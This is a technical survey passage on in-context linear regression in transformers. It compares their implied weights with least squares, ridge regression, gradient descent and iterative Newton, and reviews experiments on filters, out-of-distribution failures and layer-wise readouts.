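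The coefficients also helped to explain the transformer's preference for low frequencies. Neural networks often learn low-frequency functions first, so the transformer might have favoured them whatever its training data. But low frequencies were also more common in the mixture, with frequency 1 in all ten families and frequency 10 in only one. Panwar and colleagues reversed this imbalance in another mixture, with frequencies up to 5, by including the highest frequency in every family and the lowest in only one. The transformer trained on it favoured high frequencies in short contexts, as expected if the preference comes from the training data.

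That mixture took much longer to learn, and training failed on a version with frequencies up to 10. So low-frequency functions may still be easier for a transformer to learn during training, even if a trained transformer has no built-in bias toward them when it processes a context.

### Two posterior means during training

The distribution of training tasks also matters when the number of tasks is finite. In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on fixed sets of K eight-dimensional weight vectors, with 15 examples per context and a noise variance of 0.25. They tested the models on new weight vectors drawn from the same standard normal distribution as the training vectors.

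Two predictors are natural candidates here. Ridge regression is the posterior mean if every weight vector is possible. If only the K training vectors are possible, the posterior mean is the weighted average

w = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−2‖y − Xwᵢ‖²),

where the factor of 2 comes from the noise variance. This average gives the most weight to the training vectors that best fit the context. It predicts well on the training tasks but usually poorly on new ones.

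At the end of training, transformers trained on up to 64 tasks matched the finite average on new tasks, and those trained on at least 4,096 matched ridge regression. Those trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks matched neither. They first generalised to new tasks as well as ridge regression, then got worse as training continued, which Panwar and colleagues call forgetting. At its best point in training, a transformer trained on 256 tasks matched ridge regression at every context length, but it ended up between ridge regression and the finite average.

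Panwar and colleagues supported these matches by measuring the distance between the implied weights and each predictor's weights at several points in training. This is useful because a transformer's loss can be halfway between the losses of two predictors even when its function does not lie between theirs.

### Linear attention and gradient descent

von Oswald and colleagues studied much smaller models, made only of linear attention layers. Each context had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs and no noise. They trained a single layer on new tasks at every step, and chose the learning rate for one step of gradient descent by a search over 10,000 tasks. They then compared the sensitivities of the two predictors, which for this model are the implied weights.

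Across five training runs, the cosine between the sensitivities of the trained layer and those of one gradient descent step approached 1, and both the distance between the sensitivities and the difference in predictions fell close to zero. The cosine is informative because one step of gradient descent is still far from least squares. With ten random inputs in ten dimensions, least squares recovers the true weights w, while one step gives a multiple of Sw. For uniform inputs, the typical cosine between w and Sw is only about 0.71, and even with the best learning rate, one step leaves about half of the squared error. The trained layer therefore matched a specific, fairly inaccurate predictor, not just a good solution to the task.

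A single layer of linear attention can compute only a limited set of functions, though, so training could produce little other than something like a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the parameters directly, which provided evidence that sensitivities could not. After they corrected for differences in scale, the trained parameters matched those of their hand-built gradient-descent layer, and a layer with the average of the two sets of parameters had the same loss.

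With more layers, the sensitivities pointed to a different algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues applied one trained layer twice and compared it with two steps of gradient descent. The two were well aligned early in training, but the cosine fell as the model became more accurate than gradient descent. The trained model instead agreed almost perfectly with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

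xⱼ ← (I − γS)xⱼ.

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which lowers the condition number of the moment matrix and speeds up convergence. An eigenvalue s of S becomes s(1 − γs)². In the two-example context from earlier, with γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues change from 2.62 and 0.38 to 1.43 and 0.35, and the condition number falls from 6.9 to 4.0.

A five-layer model's implied weights also matched those of GD++ almost perfectly, but only after von Oswald and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. This match is weaker evidence than the one-layer match because GD++ had more freedom to fit the model. Averaging the trained and hand-built parameters now increased the loss, at least with the simple scale correction that had worked before, so they could not show that the parameters corresponded.

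They also used sensitivities on a non-linear task, fitting sine waves. They compared a model that had a feed-forward network followed by linear attention with a similar network whose output layer took one step of gradient descent. The predictions and sensitivities of the two were again closely aligned. Because the model is non-linear, this agreement is weaker evidence than in the linear case. Models with softmax attention and layer normalisation, which are closer to a standard transformer, matched their construction less closely than models with linear attention did.

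### Contexts unlike the training data

These comparisons mostly use contexts from the training distribution, and a transformer that matches an algorithm there may not match it elsewhere. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of the inputs or scaled up the true weights, the loss of their single linear layer still followed that of gradient descent.

Larger transformers have not always behaved like gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on noiseless problems with 20 examples and five dimensions. It was tested on problems with unfamiliar label distributions, but with input matrices whose eigenvalues were similar to those in training. Gradient descent converges at the same rate on such problems, because its rate depends on the inputs, not the labels. The transformer's errors rose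 much more than gradient descent's. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also argue that matching the performance of least squares does not show that a transformer has learned it.

Doubling every label in a context doubles the weights from least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton. Researchers can test whether a transformer's implied weights also double. If a transformer matches least squares on familiar contexts but fails this test, it computes something else on the contexts with doubled labels.

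### Models that write out the weights

In some recent experiments the transformer outputs the weight vector directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from predictions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) calls this task in-context weight prediction. The transformer generates intermediate estimates before its final answer, each corresponding to one iteration of an optimisation algorithm.

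*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies the same task with a single layer of linear attention. The model learns the heavy-ball method, a faster form of gradient descent that adds part of the previous step to each new one. Its successive weight estimates make the algorithm much easier to identify than a final prediction would. But these transformers have to output weights, so they don't show whether a transformer trained only to predict labels forms a weight vector internally.

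### Language models

All of the transformers above are small and were trained specifically for regression or similar tasks. There is much less evidence about general language models, because researchers have rarely fitted implied weights to their numerical predictions.

One exception is *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), which fitted linear coefficients to the predictions of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much less capable than those of late 2026. The paper used one synthetic dataset and five medical ones. Each prompt described the task and instructed the model to predict like a linear model. Capstick et al. asked for predictions on 25 random inputs and fitted an intercept and one coefficient per feature, using log-odds when the task was to classify patients. They did this five times for each of 100 wordings of the task description, first without labelled examples and then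 with them.

Without examples, the model's predictions on the medical datasets were close to linear, but the coefficients were often centred near zero. When Capstick and colleagues asked the model directly what it expected each coefficient to be, it gave different distributions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum difference), the gap between the stated and implied distributions ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The researchers suspect that the model had relevant medical knowledge but failed to use it when making predictions. Prediction accuracy alone could not have distinguished this from a lack of knowledge.

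With labelled examples, the model still gave mostly linear predictions on the diabetes and heart disease datasets. On the breast cancer and thyroid datasets the linear fit was poor, so the coefficients there describe little of what the model did. Capstick and colleagues did not run this test on the infection data, which are private.

For the two datasets with a good fit, they tested whether the model updated its coefficients by Bayes' rule. They treated the coefficients fitted without examples as a prior, calculated the posterior that the examples should produce, and compared it with the coefficients fitted after the model had seen the examples. The calculated and fitted distributions were similar for diabetes but differed for heart disease.

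This test is less direct than the one Panwar and colleagues used. It treats the variation between repeated fits as the model's uncertainty about the coefficients, though some of that variation comes from the wording of the prompt and random sampling of the output. A model that always predicted with the exact posterior mean would fail the test because its fits would show almost no variation. Because GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to imitate a linear model, the result also partly measures how well it followed instructions. Capstick and colleagues expected more capable models to produce more consistently linear predictions, which would make their coefficients easier to interpret.

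## Which algorithms implied weights can tell apart

Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton all compute their weights by multiplying the moment vector by a matrix that depends only on S. These matrices differ only in the function they apply to S's eigenvalues. A transformer's implied weights give estimates of that function, so they can separate two candidate algorithms only at eigenvalues where the two functions differ.

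### One formula for the candidates

S is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, with eigenvalues sᵢ. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the context inputs along its eigenvector, so it is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot. Let bᵢ = vᵢ·Xᵀy be the component of the moment vector along vᵢ. Every candidate's weight vector is then

w = Σᵢ g(sᵢ) bᵢ vᵢ,

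where the function g depends on the method.

For ridge regression, S + λI has the same eigenvectors as S and eigenvalues sᵢ + λ, so g(s) = 1/(s + λ). Least squares is the case λ = 0. For gradient descent, let c be the weight along one eigenvector. Each step changes c to c + η(b − sc), which multiplies its difference from the least-squares value b/s by 1 − ηs. If c starts at zero, k steps give g(s) = (1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ)/s. For iterative Newton, let m be the eigenvalue of M along the same direction. Each iteration squares 1 − sm, which starts at 1 − αs², so after k iterations g(s) = (1 − (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ))/s. In a direction where s = 0, b is also zero and every candidate has zero weight.

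Statisticians call g a filter. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026) and *Sharp convergence rates for Spectral methods via the feature space decomposition method* (2025) use filters to treat ridge regression and gradient descent as members of one family. The product s·g(s) is the share of the least-squares weight that a method keeps in each direction.

In the running example, with inputs (1,0) and (1,1) and labels 1 and 3, the eigenvalues of S are 2.618 and 0.382.

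| Method | g(2.618) | g(0.382) | Share kept, strong direction | Share kept, weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.382 | 2.618 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.276 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.276 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.095 |
| One Newton iteration, α = 0.2 | 0.329 | 0.151 | 0.862 | 0.058 |

The candidates differ most in the weak direction. That direction accounts for 72% of the squared distance between the least-squares and ridge weights, even though the moment vector's component there is only 0.449, compared with 4.980 in the strong direction.

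The differences grow as s approaches zero. The least-squares filter increases without limit, the ridge filter levels off at 1/λ, and the filter for k gradient steps levels off at kη. The filter for an unfinished Newton iteration falls to zero, roughly as 2ᵏαs, so it is the only one of these filters that increases with s when s is small.

With 20-dimensional inputs, contexts of about 20 examples separate the filters best, because the non-zero eigenvalues of S then differ most in relative size. For standard normal inputs in many dimensions, these eigenvalues lie roughly between (√n − √d)² and (√n + √d)², where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. With d = 20, the range is 5 to 45 for five examples and 20 to 180 for 80 examples, so the largest eigenvalue is about nine times the smallest non-zero one in both cases. With about 20 examples, the smallest is close to zero, which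 makes the ratio much larger.

### Estimating the filter

If u is a transformer's implied weight vector for one context, the filter at each eigenvalue is

g(sᵢ) = (u·vᵢ)/bᵢ.

One context gives at most d points on the curve, and contexts with different eigenvalues give others. The estimates of g are least precise when bᵢ is small. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the fitted weight changes the estimate by 0.02 in the strong direction and by 0.22 in the weak one. Pooling contexts with similar eigenvalues reduces this error.

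The estimates also test whether the formula applies. If it does, directions with the same eigenvalue must give the same ratio in every context, whatever the labels. One-pass stochastic gradient descent fails this test because its weights depend on the order of the examples. The posterior means for the non-Gaussian priors of Panwar and colleagues also fail, because those priors assign higher probability to some weight vectors than to others of the same length.

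### Procedures with the same outputs

An estimate of g does not show how the network computes it. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent and iterative Newton both converge to g(s) = 1/s, and inverting S directly gives the same function. Procedures that give the same weights for every context make the same prediction for every query, so testing more contexts or queries cannot tell them apart. For example, most of the networks that Hagiwara trained matched least squares without closely tracking the textbook formula's divisor.

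A network with a fixed number of layers can run only a fixed number of steps of an iterative method, so the method never converges completely. The remaining error can show up in directions where the input covariance has small eigenvalues, so ill-conditioned inputs, such as those Fu and colleagues used, are especially informative.

Gradient descent stopped before convergence can also compute the same function as penalised regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that, with a small enough step size, every iterate of gradient descent is the exact solution of a penalised regression. The penalty is wᵀQw instead of λ‖w‖², where the matrix Q depends on S and the number of steps. In the running example, one gradient step gives the weights (1, 0.75). Penalised regression with Q = 4I − S gives the same weights, because its solution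 is (S + Q)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀy/4.

Ordinary ridge regression uses the same λ in every direction, so it can only approximate gradient descent. To reproduce a method's weight in a direction with eigenvalue s, it would need a penalty of 1/g(s) − s. For ridge regression this penalty is λ in every direction, but for the single gradient step it is 1.382 in the strong direction and 3.618 in the weak one. Plotting 1/g(s) − s against s would therefore distinguish the two methods if the contexts cover a wide range of eigenvalues.

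Ridge regression can still approximate early-stopped gradient descent well. Ali and colleagues studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where t is the number of steps times the step size. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t behaves similarly. Gradient flow keeps a share 1 − exp(−ts) of the least-squares weight, while ridge regression keeps ts/(1 + ts), which is lower by at most 0.204. They proved that the expected squared error of gradient flow's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression for every t. The ratio is at most 1.22 if both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over random true weights. Error curves are therefore a poor way to tell the two methods apart.

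### Noise and prior variance

Adding noise to the labels is one way to make the candidates disagree, because least squares is then no longer the posterior mean. Akyürek and colleagues did this on eight-dimensional problems, varying the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the true weights. They measured the prediction distance between the transformer and ridge regression with various penalties, averaged over contexts with fewer than eight examples. For every combination of variances, the best-fitting penalty was λ = σ²/τ², which minimises expected error.

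This result rules out the explanation that transformers always learn least squares, or ridge regression with some default penalty. Like any match to the posterior mean, it is weak evidence about how the network computes its predictions.

The shortest contexts provide little of the evidence about λ, which comes mostly from contexts long enough to have small nonzero eigenvalues. A single standard normal input in eight dimensions has a squared length of about 8, so ridge regression keeps about 97% of the least-squares weight with λ = 0.25 and 89% with λ = 1. In a direction with eigenvalue s = 0.25, it keeps 50% and 20% for the same two values of λ.

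Hill and colleagues trained one transformer with noisy labels and another without noise, then tested both on noiseless contexts. The one trained with noise had errors similar to those of ridge regression, and higher than those of least squares or the other transformer. It had apparently learned a fixed ridge penalty during training, and did not lower it when the labels in the context fitted a linear rule exactly. A transformer trained on varied noise levels might learn to adjust its penalty, since Bai and colleagues showed that transformers can choose a ridge penalty by its validation error.

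### Depth and hidden size

On noiseless data, training rewards a close match to least squares, so if a transformer matches a different algorithm, the cause is a limit of the network or its training. Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers, optimising the hidden size for each depth, and again compared predictions on contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. One-layer transformers were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was still poor. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

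A similar progression appeared as hidden size increased. Solutions resembling ridge regression required a hidden size of at least 16 for eight-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The Sherman–Morrison construction needs a hidden size that grows as d², so Akyürek and colleagues suggest that trained transformers use their hidden states more efficiently than the construction does.

They describe these changes as transitions between algorithms. But the comparison finds only the closest candidate on a list, and the list's only version of full-batch gradient descent takes a single step. A network that took several steps could therefore appear to use ridge regression. In the running example, the candidates are least squares, ridge regression with λ = 1 and one gradient step with η = 0.25. Of these, ridge regression is closest to the weights after two to six gradient steps, and least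 squares is closest from the seventh step onward. A network that ran one gradient step per layer would produce the same sequence of matches without changing its algorithm.

This example shows that the order of the matches is weak evidence for separate algorithms. It covers only one context and one step size, so it does not show that Akyürek and colleagues' transformers ran gradient descent. A better test would add gradient descent with two, three and four steps to the list, or estimate g.

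Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, found a similar progression on a harder problem, in which the hidden quantity that links inputs to outputs changes over time. The best linear method here is the Kalman filter, which predicts how the hidden quantity will change and then corrects the prediction with each new observation. Small models with short contexts made predictions that resembled those of stochastic gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, all of which treat the hidden quantity as constant. Larger models with longer contexts came close to the Kalman filter. If the hidden quantity never changes, the Kalman filter gives the same predictions as ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², so ordinary regression data could not have separated the two.

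### Few and many training tasks

Another way to separate candidate algorithms is to limit the number of weight vectors in the training data. The posterior mean is then the finite average described earlier, which weights each training vector by how well it fits the context. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared eight-layer transformers with this average and with ridge regression. The problems had eight dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25.

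With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers predicted like the finite average and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the finite average's did.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformers more training data for the same number of tasks, by using larger batches or more training steps. This made the predictions less like ridge regression between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, and more like it from 2¹⁵ tasks upwards. Panwar and colleagues found a match to ridge regression in a nearly identical setting with 4,096 (2¹²) tasks, which is below the threshold by this criterion. Longer training might have weakened that match.

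Above the threshold, the match to ridge regression is more informative than in the noise experiment. The finite average has the lowest possible training loss, so a transformer that predicts like ridge regression has not fully minimised its loss. The training objective alone therefore cannot explain the match.

Raventós and colleagues tested the explanation that the transformer remembers its training vectors only imprecisely. They replaced each vector in the finite average with a normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. At a moderate number of tasks, the transformer still predicted better than this smoothed average. Increasing the hidden size from 128 to 1,024 did not change the threshold, which also counts against a simple shortage of memory. Weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, lowered the threshold. The threshold rose roughly in proportion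 to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32.

They also tested weight vectors on paths between pairs of training vectors. In the middle of these paths, a transformer trained on 32 tasks had the same error as the finite average. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the finite average but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

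Implied weights offer a further test. The finite average can only produce weights that are averages of the training vectors, so its weights cannot keep doubling when all the labels double, while ridge regression's weights can.

### Models as mixtures of strategies

A transformer whose predictions fall between two estimators does not fit the description of a network running one known algorithm. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that such a model combines two predictors:

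prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G.

M is the memorising predictor, which assumes that the task comes from the training set. G is the generalising predictor, which assumes that it comes from the distribution that produced the training set. In linear regression, M is the finite average and G is ridge regression. The weight p depends on the training run, not on the context:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−a)·ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β)·log 2.

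Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the predictors M and G. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data needed to describe each predictor. The constants a, β and γ come from a fit to the transformer's predictions.

M must store every training vector, so it is usually more complex than G. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours G. The loss term grows with N and eventually favours M, which explains why some transformers generalise first and then lose the ability. With more tasks, M becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch from G to M takes longer.

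In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average, including in training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit its constants. They also measured each transformer's relative distance from the two predictors, on a scale from 0 at G to 1 at M. This distance had a correlation of 0.99 with p.

Relative distance alone would be weak evidence, since a model equally far from M and G scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither. Implied weights provide a stricter test. Both predictors are linear in the query, so the mixture's implied weights are

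u = p·w_M + (1 − p)·w_G,

where w_M and w_G are the weights of M and G. For each context, u should lie on the line segment between w_M and w_G, at a position given by p. The position should also be the same in every context, because p is fixed by training. If it moved towards M when the context closely fitted a training task, the model would be weighing the predictors afresh for each prompt, which this formula does not allow.

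Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with many tasks, arguing that training always moves a transformer towards M, but more slowly when there are more tasks. Their evidence comes from a different problem, in which the model predicts the colour of balls drawn from an urn. Their formula also allows the move towards M to take almost unlimited time when M and G make nearly the same predictions, so the two groups' claims may be hard to tell apart within any practical training run.

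The account is an alternative to the claim that a transformer runs a single known algorithm, because calling an intermediate model "ridge regression" would leave out a systematic part of its predictions. But it describes only outputs, so a network could compute M and G separately and add them, or compute the mixture some other way. Wurgaft and colleagues also limit their analysis to two predictors and to contexts from the training tasks.

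### Contexts outside the training distribution

If a transformer runs a general algorithm, it should still match that algorithm on contexts unlike those in its training. Hill and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless 20-dimensional problems with 40 examples. In their main experiment, all training inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace, but the true weights were not restricted to it.

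The transformer did well on new contexts from the training subspace. Its errors were much larger when every input came from the perpendicular ten-dimensional subspace, and it also failed on inputs from the full space. When inputs blended the two subspaces, its error rose gradually with the share from the unfamiliar one. Training two or three times longer made no appreciable difference. Least squares can solve the regression problems in all of these cases.

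The perpendicular-subspace test is especially strong evidence because it rules out every candidate with a filter g. If the inputs and the true weights all rotate together, the labels and the eigenvalues of S stay the same. The weights of every such candidate rotate too, so its errors do not change. Rotating the training subspace onto the perpendicular one turns familiar contexts into unfamiliar ones, so least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and iterative Newton should have the same average errors on both.

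A narrower claim would be that the transformer runs least squares on the part of each input inside the training subspace and ignores the rest, which would work just as well during training. Hill and colleagues compared the transformer with this version on the blended inputs, and the transformer did not match it either.

They obtained similar results when they restricted the true weights, instead of the inputs, to a subspace, but this failure is weaker evidence because the posterior mean for such training data would also fail on weights outside the subspace. The posterior mean relies on the weights lying in the subspace, and the transformers seemed to rely on this too. When the training weights came from a subspace of 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the transformers' errors levelled off after about that many examples, whereas least squares would need 20. These transformers had adapted to their training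 distribution, as Panwar and colleagues' had.

The implied weights support the same conclusion. For one of these transformers, their components inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for those outside it. This is informative only for contexts whose true weights extend outside the subspace, because for other contexts least squares would also give weights of zero there.

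Hill and colleagues also multiplied all the inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, but those of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly. This is evidence against the transformers using least squares, but not against their using gradient descent with a fixed step size. Doubling the inputs multiplies each eigenvalue by four. In the running example, ηs then rises from 0.65 to 2.6 in the strong direction, and gradient descent diverges because ηs exceeds 2. Newton's method with a fixed α diverges as well. A transformer that had learned either method with constants suited to its training data would also fail this test.

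| Change to the context | Least squares | Gradient descent, fixed η | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the perpendicular subspace | Same errors | Same errors | Much larger errors |
| All inputs multiplied by a large factor | Almost no change | Diverges | Rapidly growing errors |

Even on familiar contexts, transformers match least squares only to limited precision. Given 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02 after division by the number of dimensions, while least squares had none. S tends to have very small eigenvalues when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, so any method whose filter levels off would make errors there. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude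 worse than gradient descent. Their transformers also had difficulty learning precise element-by-element multiplication. The transformers therefore aren't computing exact least squares, but they could be running an iterative algorithm with imprecise arithmetic.

### When the match survives

Training on more varied data can extend the match. When Hill and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs at three scales, its errors at unfamiliar scales were substantially smaller. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied varied weights in a single layer of linear attention, a model simple enough to analyze exactly.

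If the training weights come from two perpendicular subspaces, the layer provably also works for weights that combine the two, given long enough contexts, even though training never included such combinations. If the training weights come from only one subspace, the error depends on the angle between that subspace and the new weights. Experiments with the GPT-2 architecture gave the same pattern.

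This happens because the best such layer takes one gradient step and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix A. With long contexts and little noise, A becomes the projection onto the span of the training weights. If the layer was trained on one subspace and the new weight vector is at an angle θ to it, the projection keeps cos θ of the vector's length and loses sin²θ of its squared length, which is half at 45 degrees. Training on both subspaces makes the projection preserve any combination of vectors from them.

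This layer runs the same steps on every context, but it works only for weights in the span of its training data. A failure on unfamiliar contexts therefore doesn't prove that a model has no algorithm, because training can build the limits of the data into the algorithm's constants. Kwon and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found good generalisation because their test weights lay in the span of the training weights.

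*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a paper on whether general-purpose models can replace specialised ones, draws a stronger conclusion from Hill and colleagues' results. It treats them as a counterexample to the claim that good in-context regression shows that a model uses a general procedure, and considers them consistent with memorisation. The counterexample is sound for the transformers Hill and colleagues tested. The memorisation explanation is less convincing, at least if memorisation means storing solutions, because these transformers predicted well for weight vectors they had never seen, as long as the inputs were familiar.

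Hill and colleagues' evidence from hidden states is also compatible with a learned procedure that works only on familiar inputs. On familiar contexts, the final hidden states varied mainly along two directions that stayed almost the same across contexts. A statistical test based on these directions accepted 94% of contexts from the training subspace but only 19% of contexts from the perpendicular subspace, and the transformer made larger errors on contexts that departed more from the usual pattern. These results help identify when the transformer is likely to fail, but they don't show how it computes its predictions when it succeeds.

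## Implied weights at successive layers

A well-trained transformer's final predictions are close to those of the posterior mean, so they are weak evidence of its method, but predictions from its intermediate layers can be more informative. Gradient descent and iterative Newton both converge to the least-squares solution on noiseless data, but they pass through different weights on the way and need different numbers of steps. If each layer of a transformer carries out part of an iterative method, the implied weights after successive layers should follow that method's path.

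### Two paths to least squares

In the two-example context, both methods converge slowest along the eigenvector of S with the smaller eigenvalue, 0.382. The table shows what share of the least-squares weight in that direction iterative Newton (α = 0.2) has recovered, and how many gradient steps (η = 0.25) recover the same share.

| Newton iterations | Share recovered | Gradient steps for the same share |
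|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 18.9 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 37.8 |

Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the result. If every layer of a network performed the same number of Newton iterations, the matching number of gradient steps would therefore grow by a constant factor from layer to layer, whereas it would grow by a constant amount if every layer took the same number of gradient steps.

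The paths also differ in shape. Suppose each method has recovered half of the least-squares weight in one direction. In a direction whose eigenvalue is a quarter as large, gradient descent with small steps has recovered about 16% of the weight, and iterative Newton about 4%.

### A readout for every layer

Fu and colleagues looked for such a path in a 12-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. They trained it on the same noiseless problems that Garg and colleagues used, with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. The network's own readout is fitted only to the last layer, so they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on each layer's hidden states to predict the labels. This gave them 12 predictors, each with its own implied weights for every context.

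They compared each of these predictors with a candidate algorithm after various numbers of steps, and recorded the number of steps that gave the highest similarity. They did this once with similarity measured by the cosine between implied weights, and again with the cosine between error vectors.

The predictions improved with depth. With more than 20 examples in the context, the error fell faster and faster from layer 3 to layer 8, as it does for iterative Newton, and then more slowly. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make the last layers precise because the error is already tiny.

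They repeated the experiment on ill-conditioned inputs, whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. They drew new directions for each context, so the network could not learn one fixed rescaling that would even out the variances.

The next table gives the best-matching step counts for the implied weights, with the cosine in brackets.

| Layer | Newton, standard inputs | Gradient descent, standard inputs | Newton, ill-conditioned | Gradient descent, ill-conditioned |
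|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.872) | 50 (0.772) | 3 (0.662) | 100 (0.625) |
| 4 | 5 (0.915) | 50 (0.880) | 6 (0.838) | 100 (0.829) |
| 5 | 8 (0.939) | 50 (0.934) | 9–10 (0.920) | 200 (0.916) |
| 6 | 11 (0.954) | 100 (0.959) | 14 (0.932) | 500 (0.935) |
| 7 | 14 (0.968) | 200–350 (0.973) | 17 (0.905) | 1,400–1,800 (0.911) |
| 8 | 15 or more (0.970) | 300 or more (0.975) | 20 (0.931) | 2,800 or more (0.934) |
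| 12 | 18 or more (0.974) | 650 or more (0.978) | 21 or more (0.935) | 3,000 (0.933) |

### Step counts and similarity

On standard inputs, the number of iterative Newton iterations that matches each layer rises by three per layer from layer 3 to layer 7. The error vectors give nearly the same result, with 2 iterations at layer 3 and 20 at layer 9. On ill-conditioned inputs, the number rises slightly faster, and the total is again about 21.

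The number of gradient steps grows much faster. On ill-conditioned inputs, it rises from 200 at layer 5 to 500 at layer 6 and at least 1,400 at layer 7. This pattern could not occur if each layer took the same fixed number of gradient steps.

Three more Newton iterations multiply the matching number of gradient steps by eight in any single direction, but the observed factor is only about three per layer. The factors differ because the best match depends on many directions at once. Both methods recover the strong directions before the weak ones. The eigenvalue at which half of the weight has been recovered falls as 1/t for t gradient steps and as 1/2^(k/2) for k Newton iterations. The matching t therefore grows as 2^(k/2), which is a factor of 2.8 for three iterations.

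Iterative Newton is clearly more similar to the transformer than gradient descent is only in the early layers, at layers 3 and 4 on standard inputs and at layer 3 on ill-conditioned ones. On standard inputs, gradient descent has the higher cosine similarity from layer 6 onwards. At layer 12, the cosines are 0.978 for gradient descent and 0.974 for Newton on standard inputs, and 0.933 and 0.935 on ill-conditioned ones. Newton's early lead may come from the choice of step counts. Fu and colleagues tested gradient descent after one step, but the next count they tested was 50 on standard inputs and 100 on ill-conditioned ones. At layer 3 on standard inputs, the cosines for one step and 50 steps are 0.771 and 0.772, so an intermediate count could well match better than either.

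The case for Newton's method therefore depends on how many gradient steps best match each layer, and some of these counts are imprecise. At layer 8 on standard inputs, every count from 300 to 1,300 steps gives a cosine of 0.975. The best count is easier to pinpoint on ill-conditioned inputs, but the comparison stops at 3,000 steps, where the cosine at layer 12 is still rising. The clearest evidence that the step count multiplies from layer to layer comes from layers 5 to 8 on ill-conditioned inputs.

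Fu and colleagues found similar trends in a network with one head per layer, in a 24-layer network, and with slightly noisy labels. For the noisy labels, they applied iterative Newton to S + λI instead of S.

### Where weights and errors disagree

In the first two layers, implied weights provide information that errors alone do not. After layer 1, the network's errors have a cosine of 0.95 with those of one gradient step and 0.92 with those of one Newton iteration, but the corresponding cosines between implied weights are only 0.07 and 0.00. The errors alone might suggest that the network has already begun to run one of these algorithms.

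The likely explanation is that these hidden states contain almost nothing useful for predicting the label, so the best readout predicts roughly zero and its error on each example is roughly minus the label. A method that has barely started also predicts roughly zero, so it makes almost the same errors, whatever direction its weights point in.

### Context length and the span of the inputs

Fu and colleagues also plotted the similarity of the implied weights against the number of examples for layers 2, 3 and 12. Layer 2's weights resembled none of the candidates'. Layer 3's weights were closest to those of least squares in very short contexts and to those of iterative Newton in longer ones. The match with least squares means little, because the candidates' weight vectors point in nearly the same direction when there are few examples.

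Layer 12 matched least squares from the second example onwards, except for a dip at around 20 examples that did not appear in its similarity to iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues suggest that double descent causes the dip. Double descent is a peak in the error of least squares when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. But that peak requires noise or some other mismatch with the linear rule, and these labels have neither, so with exact arithmetic least squares recovers the true weights from 20 examples.

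A more likely cause is that S has some very small eigenvalues at that point and the transformer recovers too little weight in the corresponding directions. Iterative Newton stopped before it converges also recovers too little weight there, so its similarity to the transformer does not dip. Gradient descent stopped early would also recover too little.

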